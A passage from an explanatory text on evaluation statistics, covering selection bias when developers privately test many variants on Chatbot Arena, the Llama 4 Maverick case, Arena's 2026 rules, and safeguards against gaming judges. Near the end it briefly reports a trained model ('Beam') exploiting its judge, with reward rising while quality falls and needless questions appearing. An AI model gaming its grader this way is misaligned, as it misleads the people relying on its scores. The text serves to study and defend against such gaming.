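If the variants' true strengths also vary, with standard deviation τ, part of the winner's lead is real. The average lead over a typical variant is c_N √(τ² + σ²), and the real share is τ²/(τ² + σ²). With ten variants and both standard deviations at 10 points, the average lead is 22 points, of which 11 are real. Rating the winner on new matches removes the other 11 on average.

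### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Developers can optimise against a public leaderboard by entering several versions of a model and publishing the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice at Chatbot Arena using records of about 2 million comparisons. They found 27 anonymous models from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Meta tested its models shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models in the Arena.

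Two identical copies of a Cohere model, entered under different names as a test, received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so if these are 95% intervals, each rating had a standard error of about 11 points. Chance could then easily produce a 17-point difference between equal models, but a developer that published only the higher rating would still benefit from it.

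Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1059 and 1097. This difference is about twice its standard error, so it is more likely to be partly real.

Their simulation is less informative because the size of the gain depends mainly on how much they assumed the variants would differ. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20, although testing more variants should produce a larger gain. The formula above implies that the variants' ratings had a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and about 27 in the second.

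Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, made the same objection in its reply. Arena calculated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. The simple formula gives a similar 14 points. But with 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's later policies, the best of 27 equal variants would be rated about 22 points too high. The bias is therefore real, but it is much smaller than 100 points if the variants are equally good.

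Arena also argued that any larger gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is useful. This is true if "better" means preferred by Arena's voters. But a developer with 27 variants can also pick the one whose style suits those voters best, and new votes won't remove that advantage because the voters do prefer that style.

Access to the platform's data may have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language-model judge, so it doesn't measure how much a model would gain with human voters. The result still suggests that a model can adapt to one arena's questions without improving much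 elsewhere.

The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues described it as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies, and found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test several variants, and that large companies entered more models because they developed more.

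People can also manipulate a crowdsourced rating directly by voting dishonestly, which is a problem of platform security more than of optimisation.

### Llama 4 and the rules in 2026

In the Llama 4 case, the rating belonged to a different model from the one people could download. Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to Arena's April 2025 statement (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

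This case combines optimising for the judge with failing to check the entry. The same mistake can occur in an evolutionary run, for example if someone rates a prompt with one model and then uses it with another.

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. In September 2025 the organisation, then called LMArena, published a policy of marking scores based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on April 30, 2026, developers whose models are available early on the platform must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they plan to release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it turns out to be different.

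Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers privately test several variants before a release and sets no fixed limit. Singh and colleagues had proposed a limit, such as three variants at a time, and a ban on withholding any results. Arena still shares the results of anonymous tests only with the developer.

New votes reduce the resulting bias gradually if Arena combines them with the old ones. If a score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes would leave it about 7 points too high. A score based only on the new votes would not have this bias.

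Arena has also changed which models are compared. Singh and colleagues found that the busiest Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. They also counted 205 models that had practically stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In 2025, a higher score made a model more likely to appear. In its 2026 policies, Arena says the chances are typically equal, with some adjustments, and promises a public list of retired models. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, extra comparisons make a rating more precise without raising it, so unequal sampling matters mainly because it gives some developers more data.

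### Which safeguards work

No single safeguard prevents every way of gaining points without improving. The table shows what each one covers.

| Safeguard | Protects against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judge for the final evaluation | Exploiting one judge's quirks | Biases that both judges share |
| Spot checks against known answers | Any gain that doesn't improve accuracy | Needs tasks with known answers |
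| Fixed anchors and schedule | Choosing opponents or filling the pool | Tricks that work only against the anchors |
| Limit on entries | Part of the gain from picking the luckiest | Even two entries give an advantage |
| New matches for the winner | The gain from picking the luckiest | The judge's biases |
| Early stopping | Long exploitation of a judge | Needs an outside measure to show when to stop |
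| Human review | Habits that people notice and dislike | Styles that people like too much |

A separate judge is most useful if the optimiser never selects by its verdicts. If a researcher uses it to choose the best of 20 saved versions, the winner's score will again be too high. A judge from another developer is less likely to share the first judge's biases, but it may still share some, since many language models prefer longer answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues changed the judge in their prompt experiments, but even that couldn't rule out a preference that all the judges shared.

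The strongest check is to test each version on questions with known answers, provided there are enough questions. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, takes about 290 questions per version. With 50 per version, such a fall is only slightly larger than the standard error. The questions should also be kept from the optimiser, or the candidates may adapt to them.

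Fixed anchors remove the incentive to seek overrated opponents, but only if every candidate meets the same anchors equally often. The anchors also have to be strong enough. In Beam's training, the model beat the weakest anchors so reliably from the start that they provided almost no signal, and by the end the same was true of medium-sized ones.

Rating the winner again using only new matches works better than limiting the number of variants. If each rating has a standard error of 11 points, reducing the number of equally strong variants from 27 to three lowers the winner's apparent gain from 22 points to about 9. Rating the winner again removes the apparent gain completely, however many variants took part, and requires new matches for only one candidate.

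Early stopping would have saved the best version of Beam's first recipe, but the training reward alone wouldn't have shown when to stop. If the model is exploiting the judge, that reward can keep rising after quality has begun to fall. The researchers have to check an outside measure of quality often enough to notice when it peaks.

Human review can reveal problems that no grader was set up to detect, such as Beam's needless questions. It is less reliable when reviewers choose quickly between two answers, because they may prefer a confident or attractive one without checking the facts. Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes, and Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned to voters' preferences. Reviewers can catch more errors when they have time to check sources and test the answers.
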